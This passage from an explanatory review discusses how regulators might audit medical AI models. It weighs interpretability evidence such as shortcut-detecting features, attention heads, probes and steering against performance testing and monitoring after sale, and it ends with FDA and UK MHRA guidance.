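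They measured accuracy in four groups of patients, divided by whether they had the disease and whether they had a drain. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result. This is the best evidence so far that internal features can reveal a medical shortcut that the auditor did not specify, but the test was small. Each group contained 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, and 56% is still poor. Claude received no labels for drains, but the researchers had used drain labels to balance the 600 images from which they calculated the penalty.

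A second study shows that findings about a model's internals can be hard to interpret. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a transformer trained on ordinary photographs. One head concentrated on text in the top-left corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they replaced the text with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in those images and hardly changed in the others.

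They then switched off this head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images with the corner pattern and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, and that evaluations based on outputs cannot detect the problem. But the classifier may not use the text. Painting out the text and comparing the diagnoses would test this directly, because it would measure the text's effect however many components carried the information. The researchers report how painting out the text changed the head's attention, but not how it changed the diagnosis.

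Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked whether internal information can be used to correct errors. They gave 400 patient cases to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. The model identified 65 of the 144 cases that described a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction, which is a sensitivity of 45%. A probe of its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers report the difference as a 53-point gap between internal knowledge and output, but it has no clear meaning because sensitivity and AUC measure different things.

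The probe may also have used a shortcut, detecting where a case came from instead of whether it was hazardous. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source would have an AUC of about 0.83.

The attempts at correction are more informative. The researchers tried four methods, one of them on a second model, Steerling-8B, which has built-in medical concepts that users can adjust.

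| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Adjusting random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Adjusting sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting the activations of one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Adding a "truthfulness" direction, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

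Only the last method produced a clear net gain, and it left 60 of the 79 errors uncorrected. The sparse autoencoder's result is weak evidence against the tool in general, because about 1,455 of its features were active at a time, compared with 64 in Fel and colleagues' version. An authority also needs these methods less than a provider does, because it has to detect faults but can leave the provider to correct them.

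Sceptics point to a longer record of disappointments. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary, describes a unit in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence but responded to a different kind when researchers tried another dataset. Researchers also spent months identifying the components behind one task in a larger model, Chinchilla, but these components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The commentary calls the returns from such research "roughly nonexistent", which is harder to defend since Fel and colleagues' results. But the BERT case gives an auditor who finds a "marker feature" good reason to check it on images from another hospital.

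In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that developers should design models from the start so that auditors can trace outputs to internal components. Even they warn of "explanation theater", or convincing accounts that fail under scrutiny.

### Inspecting a model without copying it

Providers worry that auditors will leak their weights or data. One answer is the "de facto" white-box access described earlier. For the marker probe, the authority would send its X-rays and a program to the provider's server, which would return only the probe's accuracy. Casper and colleagues add that the authority could develop the program on a mock model and mock data, then submit the finished version to run on the real model and data.

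Such an interface is difficult to design. A small subset of the weights probably reveals little about the model, but other quantities, such as the products of weights and activations, might allow someone to reconstruct it. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting providers object to particular requests, with a procedure for resolving disputes.

Inspectors could also work on the provider's premises, in a secure room with full access to the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditing offers legal precedents, including confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI developers regularly recruit from competitors.

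With remote access, the authority also has to check that the provider ran the program on the right model. Comparing the server's outputs with those of a hospital's copy would catch an honest mistake, and the secure hardware described earlier would guard against a deliberate switch.

### The case for performance over explanation

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called explainability in healthcare a "false hope". According to Basu and colleagues, they argued that explanations added to a finished model do not reliably show when it is wrong. The trial in which clinicians followed biased models even when heatmaps revealed the bias supports this view.

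Konrad and colleagues extend the argument to internal mechanisms. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues would treat AI similarly and authorise each use separately, because performance can change abruptly between similar tasks. In one experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex task. The chest X-ray product that performed worse on younger children is a medical example of the same problem.

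They set six conditions for authorisation:

- The authorised use has clear limits.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- Someone monitors the system for failures after release.
- A named party is accountable.
- Affected people can obtain reasons and appeal.
- Rules fixed in advance state when to restrict or withdraw the system.

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not, and the overall result is the lowest score. If a hospital wanted to use the pneumonia model but had no monitoring plan, the result would be 0, however accurate or well understood the model was. A score of 1 for monitoring does not measure how good the monitoring is.

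Konrad and colleagues use the 53-point gap to argue that understanding a model does not give people control over it. The failed corrections support this better than the gap does. Their proposal depends on monitoring, which is a weak point of current practice. They cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that the documents for only 62 of them (9%) included a prospective study for monitoring after sale. Some manufacturers may have plans that these documents omit.

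### Untested failures and owed reasons

Performance tests miss failures that nobody thought to test for, and monitoring detects them only after they have affected patients. Suppose the pneumonia model's sensitivity drops from 90% to 70% at a new hospital that confirms five cases a month. If the hospital accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 25 cases, or five months, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. In that time the model would miss seven or eight patients on average, instead of the two or three it would miss at 90% sensitivity. The hospital would also have to confirm diagnoses without relying on the model, or it might never learn about the patients the model missed.

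An internal search might find the cause before any patient is harmed. Claude, for example, picked out image borders and printed text in its ratings. Konrad and colleagues can accept this, because they count internal evidence as one of four kinds of evidence that should inform an authorisation. They object only to making it the deciding condition.

Another objection is that people affected by a decision are owed reasons, however accurate the system is. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that respondents to a UK consultation wanted transparency, explainability and human responsibility for clinical judgement. Konrad and colleagues include reasons and appeals among their conditions, and cite US credit law, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Lenders can give these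 reasons without explaining every internal calculation.

When someone is entitled to reasons, those reasons must be true. If the marker raised a patient's probability from 0.40 to 0.90, a heatmap centred on the lung does not meet that duty. The hospital could meet it by running one extra query and stating that the model would have reported 0.40 without the marker.

### Where the disagreement remains

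The three positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur allow for more access when a test requires it, Casper and colleagues call current interpretability methods imperfect, and Konrad and colleagues want internal evidence where it is the only reliable signal. They differ mainly on what should happen by default. Cen and Alur would start with queries and make auditors identify what further evidence they need. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for closer scrutiny, and expect developers to limit that access unless the law prevents them.

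They also differ about what an audit is for. An authority can measure missed cases with queries alone, but it needs records to judge the provider's conduct. Assurance about untested conditions is the hardest to obtain. Casper and colleagues hope that understanding the system's mechanism will help, while Konrad and colleagues rely on monitoring and withdrawal.

For a diagnostic model, the case for access to training data is stronger than the case for access to weights. A simple count can reveal a suspicious marker in the data, whereas methods that examine the model's internals need specialists and have a mixed record. The AI Act broadly fits this ranking, since authorities can request data from the start but source code only as a last resort. However, the Act does not mention weights, which is a gap because they are still valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody recorded.

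### What US and UK regulators ask for

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers submit evidence of performance and a risk management plan, and clearly label what the AI does and its limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists transparency, bias, data quality and human factors among the criteria for applications. Transparency here mostly means information about the device as a whole. Basu and colleagues also read the draft as expecting clinicians to be able to identify a model's errors, which the evidence on heatmaps suggests is difficult.

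Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said at an industry conference that the agency still planned to finalise the guidance. MedTech Dive reported that Tarver also said manufacturers must train algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in that population. The final guidance is on the B-list of the FDA's planned documents.

A separate FDA document covers software that supports clinical decisions. According to Konrad and colleagues, the FDA asks whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so avoid relying primarily on the software. The answer helps determine whether the software is exempt from being classed as a medical device. US law does not extend this exemption to software that analyses medical images, so the pneumonia model would be a device even with a clear explanation of its outputs.

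The FDA has also published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices, as RAPS notes. It wrote them with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The principles cover a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic where that information is available.

The UK may soon put more emphasis on what happens after sale. A commission that the MHRA set up published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission recommends that hospitals first use a new model under close supervision, and that the MHRA grant fuller authorisation once the model has performed well. It also recommends continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information about each device, and stronger enforcement powers. HTN reports that the commission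 also wants greater transparency for device users.

These proposals resemble Konrad and colleagues' conditions more than Casper and colleagues' call for access to weights. They are not policy, because the government has not yet responded. The commission drew on evidence from more than 12,000 people and on workshops in which 78 members of the public discussed the regulation of medical AI. The participants gave top priority to accuracy and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI.
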